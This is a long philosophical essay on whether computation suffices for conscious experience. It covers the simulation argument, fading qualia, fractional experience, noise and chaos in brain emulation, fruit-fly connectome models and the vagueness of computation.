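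dfranke has a reasonable answer, though. In a simulated avalanche, a village disappears although there is no snow, and this doesn't show that snow has nothing to do with real avalanches. In the simulation, a representation of snow does the work that snow does on a mountain. Similarly, experience could cause our reports while a representation of experience causes the simulated ones. The cost is that the simulated philosopher would be wrong about something that seems impossible to be wrong about, and would defend the mistake with the same arguments and the same confidence as the original.

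### Three consistent positions

After reading the answers to the eight questions, dfranke concluded that computationalists could consistently hold any of three positions.

The first is scepticism about qualia. On this view, "experience" doesn't refer to anything fundamental or even well defined, and an account of what the brain computes will explain everything that seemed puzzling. One reader of dfranke's first post gave an example. Someone who says "that's a car" can explain that it has windows, and that windows are made of glass. If the questions continue, the person eventually reaches something they recognise but can describe only by saying that it looks the way it looks. Any finite system that perceives things, including a robot, will reach such a point, so the fact that we can't describe red needn't indicate anything beyond computation. This explains why red is hard to describe, but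 people who believe in qualia also want to know why seeing it feels like anything. dfranke found the position coherent but could only respond with incredulity.

The second position is that all of physics is computation. In the Game of Life, applying the rule to a cell is a basic operation, and larger computations consist of many such operations. If the laws of physics work similarly, "consciousness is just computation" means much the same as "consciousness is just physics". dfranke did not object to this but argued that it counts against substrate independence, because if the basic operations are physical events, any change to a brain's physical structure changes its algorithm.

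That holds only if experience depends on the lowest-level algorithm. A brain and a chip could differ in every basic operation and still perform the same larger computation, just as two different patterns in Life could both add 2 and 2. To use this reply, a computationalist has to say what makes the larger computation the same in both cases, which leads to the third position.

On the third position, computation is a real category in nature, and the laws that explain consciousness refer to it regardless of what material performs it. dfranke asked whether the axioms of a complete theory of everything that explained consciousness would define devices such as an AND gate. One respondent answered with an emphatic yes, arguing that neurons act as something like gates. dfranke had not expected anyone to accept this, and found it consistent but extremely implausible.

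### What do all AND gates have in common?

dfranke's objection uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the rule that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The method gives each theory an initial weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that states it. A theory that needs 1,000 more bits than its rival therefore starts with a weight about 10³⁰¹ times smaller. Physicists describe the world in terms such as particles and forces. dfranke argues that a definition in those terms would have to be enormously long to group together AND gates made from transistors, neurons and rocks in a desert, while leaving out OR gates made from the same materials.

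Physicists define an oscillator with a short equation that applies to pendulums, springs and electrical circuits alike. Chalmers similarly defines implementation as a match between the formal structure of a computation and the causal structure of a physical system. His definition doesn't mention any material, so it doesn't need a long list of them. It may not even need to separate AND gates from OR gates, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other.

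A short definition of implementation can also be hard to satisfy. If a computation has 1,000 components with ten possible values each, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a system that implements it must move reliably from each state to the correct next one. Chalmers calculates that the chance of an arbitrary set of physical states meeting these requirements is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ multiplied by itself 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times.

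In later comments, dfranke accepted that a computationalist could start from NOR gates, or from gates with three-state inputs, instead of AND gates. But the theory has to start from something, and dfranke thought that no choice would have a short definition in the language of physics. Chalmers's definition avoids choosing a gate, but it still uses "part", "state" and "cause", and someone would have to translate these into physics. It also needs restrictions on the mapping, and philosophers haven't agreed on what these should be. Until someone completes the definition, nobody can say whether it is short or enormous.

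*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* sets out a newer version of the objection, based on a talk by the blogger cube_flipper. To predict our own experiences, we need a theory of physics, a "phenomenal bridge" that specifies what experience occurs in any region of space and time, and our own location. A rival theory's bridge might connect experience directly to the brain's electromagnetic field. But a computationalist bridge first has to find the computation, perhaps through logic gates, machine code and several programming languages, and each layer makes the bridge longer.

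The post leans towards computationalism and suggests that a simple theory of implementation would probably remove the need to describe each layer separately. But it acknowledges that implementation is still unsolved, and that because a computationalist bridge starts from a physical description, it might be longer than a physical one even with such a theory.

A commenter suggested that the physical theory could grow too. If people kept moving from one material to another, a theory based on physical properties would need a new clause for each material, whereas a computationalist theory could stay the same. This is an advantage for computationalism only if the experiences also stay the same after each move, and someone who believes in the field theory would expect them to change.

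Surgeons could alter a brain's electromagnetic field without altering its computation and ask the patient whether anything felt different. cube_flipper expects the experience to change, and the post's author doesn't. The patient's answer wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the brain's computation produces that answer. If the surgeons have left the computation alone, the patient will report no difference, and a supporter of the field theory can say the patient is mistaken. If the patient does report a difference, a computationalist can say the computation must have changed.

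Because reports can't easily separate the two theories, simplicity matters more here than it usually does in science. Even so, the objection applies mainly to people who think that a basic law of nature connects computation with experience. A computationalist who thinks that experience simply is a kind of organisation doesn't need such a law. Similarly, money can be made of metal, paper or electronic records, and nobody expects the axioms of physics to define it. But this computationalist must still explain why the organisation should feel like anything.

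### What happens to the simulation argument?

The effect on the simulation argument depends on how Bostrom's premise fails. Let N be the average number of ancestor simulations for each civilisation that reaches our level, including civilisations that run none. If a simulation contains as many people as a real history, Bostrom's formula for the fraction of observers who live in simulations reduces to N/(N + 1). But his formula counts every simulated person as an observer with experiences. If only a share s of the simulations contain people who have them, the fraction becomes

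sN/(sN + 1).

Suppose N is 10 million.

| Share of simulations with experiences | Fraction of observers who are simulated |
|---|---|
| All | More than 99.9999% |
| One in a thousand | 99.99% |
| One in a million | About 91% |
| One in a billion | About 1% |
| None | 0 |

If the premise holds for some machines, the argument survives unless such machines are extremely rare among those that run simulations. If it holds for none, anyone who has experiences isn't simulated in this way. All three of Bostrom's claims could then be false, because advanced civilisations could run billions of ancestor simulations without creating any observers. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) summarises a prize-winning essay in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that complex computation can't produce consciousness. If he is right, simulations run on ordinary computers would contain no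 observers.

Bostrom's huge numbers can compensate for a small share of suitable machines, but not for doubt about the premise itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the premise holds for every machine and a 50 per cent chance that it holds for none. That person should put the chance of being simulated at no more than about 50 per cent, however large N is. This assumes that a theory doesn't become more probable just because it implies more observers, which some philosophers dispute.

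If the material matters, the share also depends on what the builders want. dfranke observes that a civilisation studying its ancestors would get everything it needed from a perfect simulator, so it would have no scientific reason to include spark plugs or any other hardware that added experience. It might use suitable machines by chance or for another purpose, but we can't infer how often from estimates of future computing power.

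Bostrom's argument is also harder to apply if simulated people have experiences that differ from ours. He infers the chance that we are simulated from the fraction of observers who are simulated, assuming that we have no information that would let us predict differences between simulated and biological experiences. He compares our position with that of people who may carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If x per cent of the population carries it, each person should put their own chance of carrying it at x per cent. If we knew that chips made every colour look duller, we would have information about a difference, but to use it we would also need to know how colours look to a biological brain, and someone who has had only one kind of experience cannot make that comparison.

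A sceptic about qualia can try to avoid the problem by counting people who reason and talk as we do, whether or not they have experiences in any further sense. dfranke objected that without consciousness all of Bostrom's probabilistic reasoning breaks down, because it becomes unclear what it means to be one of the observers. But for the sceptic, being an observer consists of reasoning and responding in certain ways, which a simulated person does. The belief that experience is something more is a greater threat to Bostrom's argument.

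One reader of *We are not living in a simulation* objected that dfranke's argument undermines itself. Everything we know about brains comes from this universe, and if this universe is a simulation, the computers running it may obey different physical laws. At most, the reader said, dfranke had shown that *we* can't create simulated people. dfranke replied that we might still be in a simulation, perhaps as real brains in vats receiving artificial signals, but that Bostrom's argument gives us no reason to think the kind of simulator this would require is likely. The reply seems right, because Bostrom's estimates of what future computers could do also rely on the physics of this universe.

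## What would errors in a running mind do to its experience?

On Bostrom's estimate, simulating the mental history of humankind could take 10³⁶ operations. A computer that got only one operation in 10²⁰ wrong would still make about 10¹⁶ mistakes along the way. Suppose that computationalism is true, and that one of the simulated people has a severe toothache when the program runs perfectly. A computationalist could give at least five answers about what happens when it runs imperfectly:

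| Answer | The toothache |
|---|---|
| The same experience | Feels exactly as it would on a perfect machine |
| A slightly different one | Is just as severe but, for example, throbs faster |
| A fainter one | Feels mild |
| A fractional amount of one | Feels just as severe, but there is less of it, as there is when one person has a toothache instead of two |
| None | Doesn't occur |

The effect of some errors on experience is fairly easy to work out. If a flipped digit makes a simulated pain neuron fire, the program carries on and the simulated person says "ouch". If experience depends on what a machine actually computes, this person feels a brief pain that the original would not have felt, much as a patient might if a surgeon stimulated the same neuron. It is harder to say what follows from errors too small to change behaviour, or from parts that could have failed but didn't.

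### The noise argument

Voltages in a brain vary continuously, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Rounding might therefore lose something essential, especially if small differences grow. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), answers this worry as follows:

1. Brains contain background noise, random fluctuations that they can't control.
2. Beyond a certain level of precision, the noise swamps any further detail. Chalmers suggests one part in 10¹⁰ as an illustration.
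3. No process in the brain can therefore rely on finer detail than that.
4. A computer that tracks every quantity to that level, or to one part in 10²⁰ to be safe, does as well as the brain itself can reliably do.

A computer simulating a brain will do something the brain might have done if its noise had been slightly different, though it may not do what the brain would have done on a particular occasion. A programmer can also add simulated noise. Chalmers concludes that, for copying our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

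*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* accepts that a system with unlimited precision could do things no computer can. For example, the digits of a single voltage could list, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually halts on all inputs. Noise would make nearly all of those digits unreadable. The paper adds that noise probably prevents any physical system from reliably carrying out a continuous computation exactly. If having a mind required exact continuous computation, brains would therefore be excluded along with computers.

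This is a good argument about what a system can do. To apply it to experience, we also have to assume that differences as small as the noise don't affect how anything feels. Even dfranke, who rejects substrate independence, thinks that a tiny change in room temperature leaves our mental states much as they were. A steady ache is also some evidence for the assumption, since it seems steady although the voltages behind it keep changing. But a fluctuation too small to affect anything later in the brain is also too small to affect whether we notice it, so we would report a steady ache even if the noise did change how it felt.

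Even if noise is harmless in brains, it doesn't follow that every system that matches a brain to within the same tolerance has the same experience. A coin that has lost a little weight through wear is still genuine, but matching a real coin's weight doesn't make a forgery genuine. Similarly, a brain with slightly different voltages is still made of neurons, so someone who thinks the material matters can agree that noise is harmless and still deny that a chip has any experience.

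Errors of the same size can also have different effects. As in a chain of analog blocks, random errors partly cancel, while errors in the same direction add up. A brain that tolerates random fluctuations might not work properly when simulated by a program that always rounds down. In Maudlin's example, the bare arm reproduces Klara's run without error but wouldn't respond correctly to any other tape.

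The noise argument therefore helps determine how much detail a copy needs if organisation is what matters, but it doesn't support that assumption.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

For that, Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, relies on a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace someone's neurons. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out the version from Chalmers's book. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has exactly the same organisation as Dave but consists of silicon chips, and Joe is halfway between them. The argument goes:

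1. Suppose that Robot has no experiences because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Surgeons could turn Dave into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. Everyone along the way would behave as Dave does.
3. Experience would have to disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron would take someone from vivid experience to none. Chalmers says that we find no such jumps elsewhere in the laws of nature, and that any neuron would be an arbitrary place for one.
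5. If it faded gradually, Joe might see the players' bright red and yellow uniforms as pale pink and murky brown. He would still say, and apparently believe, that they were bright. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience.
6. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) asks whom this argument is supposed to persuade. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* explains the difficulty. People who doubt that Robot is conscious already think that a machine can say "I see bright red" without seeing anything. These doubters have no reason to trust Joe either, because his words come from the same organisation as Robot's.

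This is a serious problem for the fifth step. Chalmers relies on the fact that conscious people usually judge their own experiences accurately, but everyone we have observed doing so had a brain made of neurons. Even some people with such brains misjudge their experiences, such as those with Anton syndrome, who are blind and don't realise it. Chalmers says that Joe, unlike them, has nothing wrong with him, because his organisation is intact. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question, since Joe's introspection is plainly failing if his experience of colour has faded.

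Mogensen also challenges the fourth step. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left. Similarly, whatever carries Joe's experience might degrade while the colours he sees stay vivid to the end. Mogensen also suggests that there may be stages at which it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, but this depends on whether experience can have borderline cases.

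Both suggestions require experience to be unified. Surgeons could start with the neurons that handle vision. If Joe then lost his sight but kept his hearing, he would again be badly wrong about his own experience. Mogensen therefore has to assume that the neurons for hearing produce experience only as part of a pattern across the whole brain, so that no single sense can disappear by itself.

Imperfect copies raise a further difficulty, because the second step requires each chip to do exactly what its neuron did. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* points out that such a chip would need detectors for many chemicals all over its surface, and a supply of chemicals to release. It might turn out that only a neuron can do the job. Suppose a more practical chip sends one wrong signal a day. A hundred billion of them would send more than a million wrong signals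 a second. If these errors changed what Joe said about the uniforms, he might correctly report that the colours looked faded, and the fading would not be implausible. So even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to copies whose errors make no difference to their organisation.

### One experience or two?

Errors could also reduce the quantity of an experience without changing how it feels. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) starts with two brains in exactly the same state. He uses "Duplication" for the view that they have two experiences and "Unification" for the view that they share one.

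Bostrom's first reason for accepting Duplication is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain. Bostrom also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere already, and Unification would imply that nobody can cause any pain.

His second reason is that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. In an infinite universe where background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few observers will measure 3.1 by chance. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common. But if identical brains share a single experience, there would be just one of each possible experience, however many observers had it, and wrong readings would be as common as right ones.

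Unification also makes experience depend on remote events. Your brain might stop producing experiences at 10:34 tonight because another brain in a distant galaxy had already been through the same states. These are strong reasons for counting two experiences, though they rely on our wanting ethics and science to work roughly as usual.

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He assumes a weak form of computationalism and imagines a computer, built with copper wires, that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. The computer is divided in four steps, starting with a single wire:

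1. A signal travels along the wire.
2. Someone imagines a flat surface that divides the wire lengthwise. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that position.
4. Someone pulls the two halves apart.

Repeating this for every wire, memory cell and gate produces two computers running the same program. Imagining a surface changes nothing, and the fourth step only moves halves that already work separately, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. No current was crossing between the halves, so the insulation doesn't block any. But if there had been an obstacle in the upper half, current would have flowed around it through the lower half, and the insulation makes that impossible. The number of minds therefore depends on what would have happened, just as the counterfactual condition makes Olympia's toothache depend on machinery that never moves.

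Someone could insulate the computer gradually by dividing one component after another. If the signals from the two halves merge again after every gate, there is still only one mind, because a single gate is too simple to have experiences. As the separate stretches get longer, one eventually becomes large enough to produce an experience on its own. There might then be two experiences of a sound but only one of a sight. Bostrom sees no problem with this, because each fragment of experience occurs either once or twice.

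The other way is to insulate every component at once with a very thin sheet, and then thicken it. Bostrom models the sheet as a device that lets a signal cross with probability P, which falls from 1 to 0 as the sheet gets thicker. If each device is set at the start to always pass signals or always block them, some parts of the computer have separate halves and others don't, as when someone insulates one component at a time. If the devices instead keep changing at random and P is high, the two halves could still behave like separate computers, but only if, by an extraordinary coincidence, no signal crossed during the whole run. Bostrom suggests that a system must be reliable to some extent to implement a computation. Since reliability comes in degrees, the second mind's existence would also be a matter of degree.

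### Gates that could have failed

The same question arises for a single computer built from unreliable parts. Most of its runs go wrong, and it then fails to carry out the program. Bostrom concentrates on a run that happens to match the program perfectly:

| Why the parts are unreliable | What happened in this run | Did the program run? |
|---|---|---|
| A chance device sometimes disables a sound gate | It never disabled one | Yes |
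| A chance device sometimes disables a sound gate | It disabled some, but their random outputs were right | No |
| Each gate by its nature gives the right output with a probability of, say, 99% | Every output was right | To some degree |

Bostrom bases the first two verdicts on Klein's account, in which it matters whether the right dispositions were active. In the third case there is no separate sound gate to switch on or off. We can imagine a series of computers, each with less reliable gates than the one before, until the gates are no better than coin tosses. The first computer runs the program and the last doesn't. Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability at some point in the series would eliminate the whole experience. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, because all the gates in each computer are equally unreliable.

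He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same, so a system might have 0.85 of a mind. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the pain feels the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less of it when one person has that pain instead of two.

Bostrom doesn't give a formula for the quantity of experience, and the obvious candidates give different results. Let q be the chance that a gate gives the wrong output. One measure is 1 − 2q, which is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for a coin toss. Another is the chance of completing n independent operations without error, (1 − q)ⁿ. With gates that are right 99 per cent of the time, the first measure is 0.98 however long the run lasts. The second is about 0.00004 after 1,000 operations and continues to fall, so a toothache would involve less and less experience the longer it lasted. Both measures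 change smoothly with q, so Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The quantity of experience also depends on the target computation. If neurons are slightly random and the target is a program without randomness, human beings have fractional experiences. A reliable computer running the same program would then contain more pain than the person it copied. But *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* allows for computations with probabilistic rules. If the target is probabilistic, the random neurons can match it exactly, and a deterministic computer may be the worse match. This is Kripke's problem again, since the neurons' behaviour fits both targets.

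It is unclear whether any real machine belongs in the third row. In a chip, a burst of thermal noise might flip a digit. If every error has a physical cause like this, a run in which no burst was strong enough to flip a digit is like the case in the first row, and the experience is complete. We get a fraction only if nothing determines in advance which output a gate will give, as may be true of some quantum events.

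Bostrom uses fractional experience to answer the argument about Joe. The quantity of Joe's experience could shrink while his colours stayed bright, so he would have no change to notice. This is less strange than Searle's version, in which a patient going blind is horrified to hear his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me". Mogensen objects that Bostrom hasn't explained how the process ends. If lowering the quantity always leaves some experience, Robot is conscious. If a vivid experience vanishes at the last replacement, it has disappeared suddenly, which Chalmers had already rejected. Bostrom could reply that hardly any experience would be left to lose by then. That reply depends on our already understanding what a hundredth of an experience is, but comparing two people with one explains only whole-number quantities of experience.

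### Exact and approximate matches

The essayist Brian Tomasik thinks we shouldn't expect to discover a correct number. He regards consciousness as something we attribute to physical systems, not an extra property beyond physics. In his view, we therefore have to decide how closely a system must resemble known minds before we attribute experiences to it.

An exact-match theory counts a system as conscious only if it performs the same computation as a known mind. If the theory specifies that computation in full detail, a single wrong digit could mean that the simulated person had no toothache. An approximate theory, which Tomasik calls "fuzzy-match", counts a system as conscious to the extent that it performs general kinds of operation, such as memory, planning, learning from rewards and spreading information widely. One wrong digit then hardly matters, unless it disrupts one of these operations.

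Tomasik prefers approximate matching, which also makes it easier to include animals whose brains differ from ours. But it can also include almost anything to a tiny degree. If reinforcement means continuing to do something and doing it more strongly, a falling ball qualifies, because it keeps falling and speeds up. Tomasik accepts that even crude physical processes may deserve a very small amount of concern.

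When a system can be interpreted as running several computations, Tomasik suggests multiplying the moral value of each by a weight and adding the results. The weight could depend on how simple the interpretation is, how reliable the system is, and whether it would have responded correctly to other inputs. A toothache on unreliable hardware would therefore count for less, as it does for Bostrom. But Bostrom's fraction is supposed to measure how much pain there is, while Tomasik's weight reflects how much we choose to care. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik uses the neuron-replacement example but disagrees sharply with Chalmers about what consciousness is.

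This removes the need for a natural tolerance for error. It will satisfy only people who think there is no further fact about whether a machine is in pain. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact could use the weights to express uncertainty about it, but the weights would not reduce the pain.

### Why small errors grow

So far, closeness has meant closeness at a particular moment or over a short run. Over a longer period, a tiny error can change everything that follows. A simple example is the rule

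x → 4x(1 − x),

which takes any number from 0 to 1 to another number in the same range. Two paths that start 0.001 apart soon have little in common:

| Step | Starting at 0.200 | Starting at 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

We can see why by writing x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ and any small error in it. The error in x grows faster at some steps and slower at others, but on average it also doubles.

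Computers commonly store such numbers with a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. After 53 doublings, the error is 2⁵³ × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 0.9, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. From then on, we can infer practically nothing from the computed value about where the exact path would be. Storing twice as many digits postpones this only to about step 106.

Mathematicians call systems with this kind of sensitivity chaotic. If parts of the brain are chaotic, an accurate copy could soon differ from the original. Suppose disturbances in some part of the brain doubled every hundredth of a second. A disturbance of one part in 10¹⁰, Chalmers's illustrative level for noise, would reach full size in about a third of a second. The brain's own noise would have the same effect, so two runs of the same brain from almost the same state would also differ. If a copy had to match the original's later states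 to count as accurate, the original would fail the same test on a second run.

The computed path can still stay close to an exact path that starts from a slightly different number. This is called shadowing. For the rule above, we can show it by working backwards. Let e be the largest error in the angle at any step, and choose an exact path that ends where the computed path ends. Going back one step halves the gap between the paths and then adds at most e/2. The gap is therefore at most e/2 one step before the end, 3e/4 two steps before, and 7e/8 three steps before, and it never exceeds e, however long the run.

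A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ in x changes the angle by at most about 10⁻⁸, with the largest changes near x = 0 and x = 1. So although the computed path is wrong for the number we typed in, it stays within about 10⁻⁸, from beginning to end, of an exact path that starts very close to that number.

If the same were true of a simulated brain, then despite its errors the copy would go through almost exactly the states that the rules prescribe for a brain that had started out very slightly different. Its experiences would resemble the original's at first and later become quite different, but the errors would not make them fainter or fractional. This supports Chalmers's claim that the copy does something the original might have done, although the copy would be a poor way to predict what the original will feel next week.

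Shadowing doesn't hold for every chaotic system, and it may not hold for the brain. Where it does hold, the exact path can still be unusual. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so if it keeps applying the rule, it must eventually return to an earlier number and repeat itself. The exact path close to the computed one then repeats too, but almost all exact paths of this rule never do. Similarly, a copied mind could follow the rules and still live a life that the original had practically no chance of living.

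Added noise can prevent such repetition. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith argues that a combination of discrete steps and noise describes the relevant brain processes well. He cites work showing that discrete versions of chaotic systems keep features such as rapid divergence if the steps are fine enough. He concludes that continuity gives the brain no special computational advantage. If so, a digital copy could have the right kind of unpredictability, even though its particular thoughts would soon differ from the original's.

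### How accurate is a simulated fly?

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a simulation as something that only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Philosophers often use "simulation" more broadly. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question, so an emulation can still be inaccurate.

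In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a model of an adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that controls a simulated body. They started from a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them, which other researchers had made from electron-microscope images of one female fly. The model has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses.

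Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals as a voltage that gradually leaks away, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an earlier fly brain model with the same type of neuron as a genuine whole-brain model with highly simplified dynamics. Minnick and colleagues kept the settings of a published brain model and didn't train theirs to behave like a fly.

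The connectome leaves out how individual neurons behave over time and how chemicals modulate them. It also lacks the electrical junctions through which some neurons pass current directly. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump partly through such junctions, so in the model its signal didn't reach the jump muscle's neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a substitute connection by hand. The software that predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases also made some mistakes, so a neuron that inhibits others in a real fly excites them in the model.

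Minnick and colleagues tested the model on 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew, and set the criteria for success in advance. For example, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons should activate a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. They repeated each test on a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners, to check that the result depended on the actual wiring. They also measured how many Kenyon cells, which encode smells, responded to an odour, and how often the simulated fly walked around obstacles to reach an odour's source.

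| Test | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways that met the criteria | 7 of 15 | Not applicable |
| Kenyon cells responding to an odour | 68% | 5–10% in real flies |
| Odour sources reached | 95% | 18% with shuffled wiring |

When Minnick and colleagues replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2 per cent of the sources. They brought the Kenyon cells' response close to a real fly's, with a median of 6.8 per cent, by weakening one class of synapse to 0.15 of its original strength.

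Minnick and colleagues also tested the model with noise by giving every neuron random background input, since the model is otherwise silent until stimulated. At an average of two input signals per second, one escape pathway still worked, but the response to sugar became too weak to pass the test. Real flies taste sugar while their neurons are constantly active. The model reproduced the sugar pathway's wiring but not its tolerance for noise, so we can't assume that a copy will withstand the same disturbances as the original.

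Researchers can also check one simulation against others. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a fly-brain network of about 140,000 neurons on 12 chips designed to work somewhat like neurons, and compared its activity statistically with that of several reference simulations. Agreement shows that the chips run the model properly, but it can't reveal a mistake in the model itself, because the reference simulations would share it.

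According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful one needs. They want tests that cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference as well as predictions of neural activity. An emulation can do well on one test and badly on another. The simulated fly reached nearly every odour source, but stronger signals to the legs on one side turned it away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. If flies have experiences, a computationalist would also have to say whether the simulated fly smells something different, something stronger or nothing at all when 68 per cent of its Kenyon cells respond instead of 5 to 10 per cent.

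## Can experience have borderline cases, as computation does?

Suppose the simulated person with a toothache runs on a chip with a 5-volt supply, and someone lowers the supply by a millionth of a volt at a time. At 5 volts the chip runs the program properly, and at 0 volts it does nothing. Somewhere in between, its gates begin to output 0s instead of 1s or 1s instead of 0s, rarely at first and then constantly. It is hard to believe that any single one of the 5 million steps takes the chip from running the program to not running it. An engineer doesn't need to find such a step. But if running the program produces the toothache, it seems there must be a last moment at which the person feels something.

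### The argument from vagueness

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Bald" is the usual example. A man without any hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, but no single hair makes the difference. One argument against computationalism is that "implements this computation" is vague and "has an experience" is not:

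1. Whether a physical system implements a given computation has no sharp boundary. Quantities such as voltage vary continuously, and people set the edges of the voltage bands and the tolerance for error by convention.
2. Whether a system is having any experience at a given moment is a sharp matter. Either there is something it is like to be that system or there isn't.
3. If having an experience were the same thing as implementing a computation, every borderline case of one would be a borderline case of the other.
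4. So having an experience is not the same thing as implementing a computation.

An engineer could stipulate a sharp boundary for computation, for example by allowing at most one error in a billion operations, but whether someone feels a toothache should not depend on that choice.

The conclusion rules out only the view that experience and computation are identical. The weaker claim that the right computation is *enough* for experience is consistent with all three premises, because it applies only to systems that definitely implement the computation. As the voltage falls, the toothache could continue into the borderline region and then stop at an exact point. The computation couldn't determine that point, because in this region it is indefinite whether the chip is performing it. Some physical detail or extra law of nature would have to determine the point, and a computationalist would then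 have to explain why such things matter only in borderline cases.

### Porter's exactness argument

Mitchell Porter, a commenter on LessWrong, bases a version of this argument on the physics of a transistor. Suppose the transistor normally holds either no electrons or 1,000, and reliably behaves as a 0 or a 1 when it does. With 569 electrons, it might not reliably behave as either. Engineers don't have to decide which state it is in, because they care only about its behaviour and design the machine so that such cases almost never arise.

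Porter thinks conscious states are different because a subject has them intrinsically, whether or not anyone attributes them on the basis of behaviour. A theory of experience therefore needs a definite answer for every physically possible state, including states that a healthy brain never enters.

Theories that refer to neurons have trouble specifying exactly which physical states produce which experiences. Suppose someone sees one shade of red when 4,000 colour neurons are firing and another when 4,001 are. We then need to know exactly what counts as a colour neuron and what counts as firing. Does a cell need nine of the right receptors, or ten? Does a pulse that dies out partway along the cell count as firing? Any exact answer seems arbitrary, so Porter concludes that experience must depend on properties that are exact at the smallest physical scale.

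One reader replied that a system can be a computer even if some of its physical states have no computational label. The labelled states are like islands, separated by wide channels of unlabelled states. A system that always stays on the islands never enters a vague computational state, and one that keeps drifting into the channels isn't a computer. This describes digital electronics well, because the circuits push voltages back to labelled states. The reader accepted that cosmic rays could knock a brain into a channel, perhaps with some experience remaining, but saw no need to worry about something we don't expect to happen. That attitude is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves open whether the person whose brain was in that state would feel anything.

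Porter compares borderline experience to a particle that has a position but no definite position, and considers both absurd. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that experience is more like a particle's position than like baldness, which has borderline cases.

### Intensity, indeterminacy and ignorance

Waking up slowly is a common example of a borderline case, but people who use it may mean quite different things:

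| Claim | The half-awake person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low intensity | Definitely has an experience, though a faint or confused one | A dim light |
| Indeterminacy | Neither definitely has an experience nor definitely lacks one | A man on the border of baldness |
| Ignorance | Definitely has one or definitely doesn't, but nobody can tell which | A coin lying under a cup |

The claim that experience is sharp conflicts only with cases where it is indeterminate whether there is any experience at all. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, defends the claim while accepting that experiences can be more or less intense, just as a very dim light is still on. A word for a kind of experience can also be vague. It may be indeterminate whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but the person definitely has a sensation. The contents of an experience can be indefinite too. Schwitzgebel (2023), in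 *Borderline consciousness*, points out that someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience are not borderline cases either, since 0.85 of a toothache is a definite amount.

Ignorance is hard to tell apart from indeterminacy. The philosopher Michael Tye gave the example of someone who listens to quieter and quieter tones through headphones until they can't say whether they heard anything. They could be unsure even if the experience stopped at an exact point. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, describes borderline conscious creatures as neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious, but philosophers disagree about what "definitely" means in such descriptions.

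Epistemicism is the theory that every vague word has an exact boundary that we can't discover. If it is true, the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald, and the chip stops running its program at one particular voltage. Computation then has a sharp boundary, so the argument against computationalism fails. Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like an exact physical description, such as "in its lowest energy state" said of an electron.

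### The case for a sharp boundary

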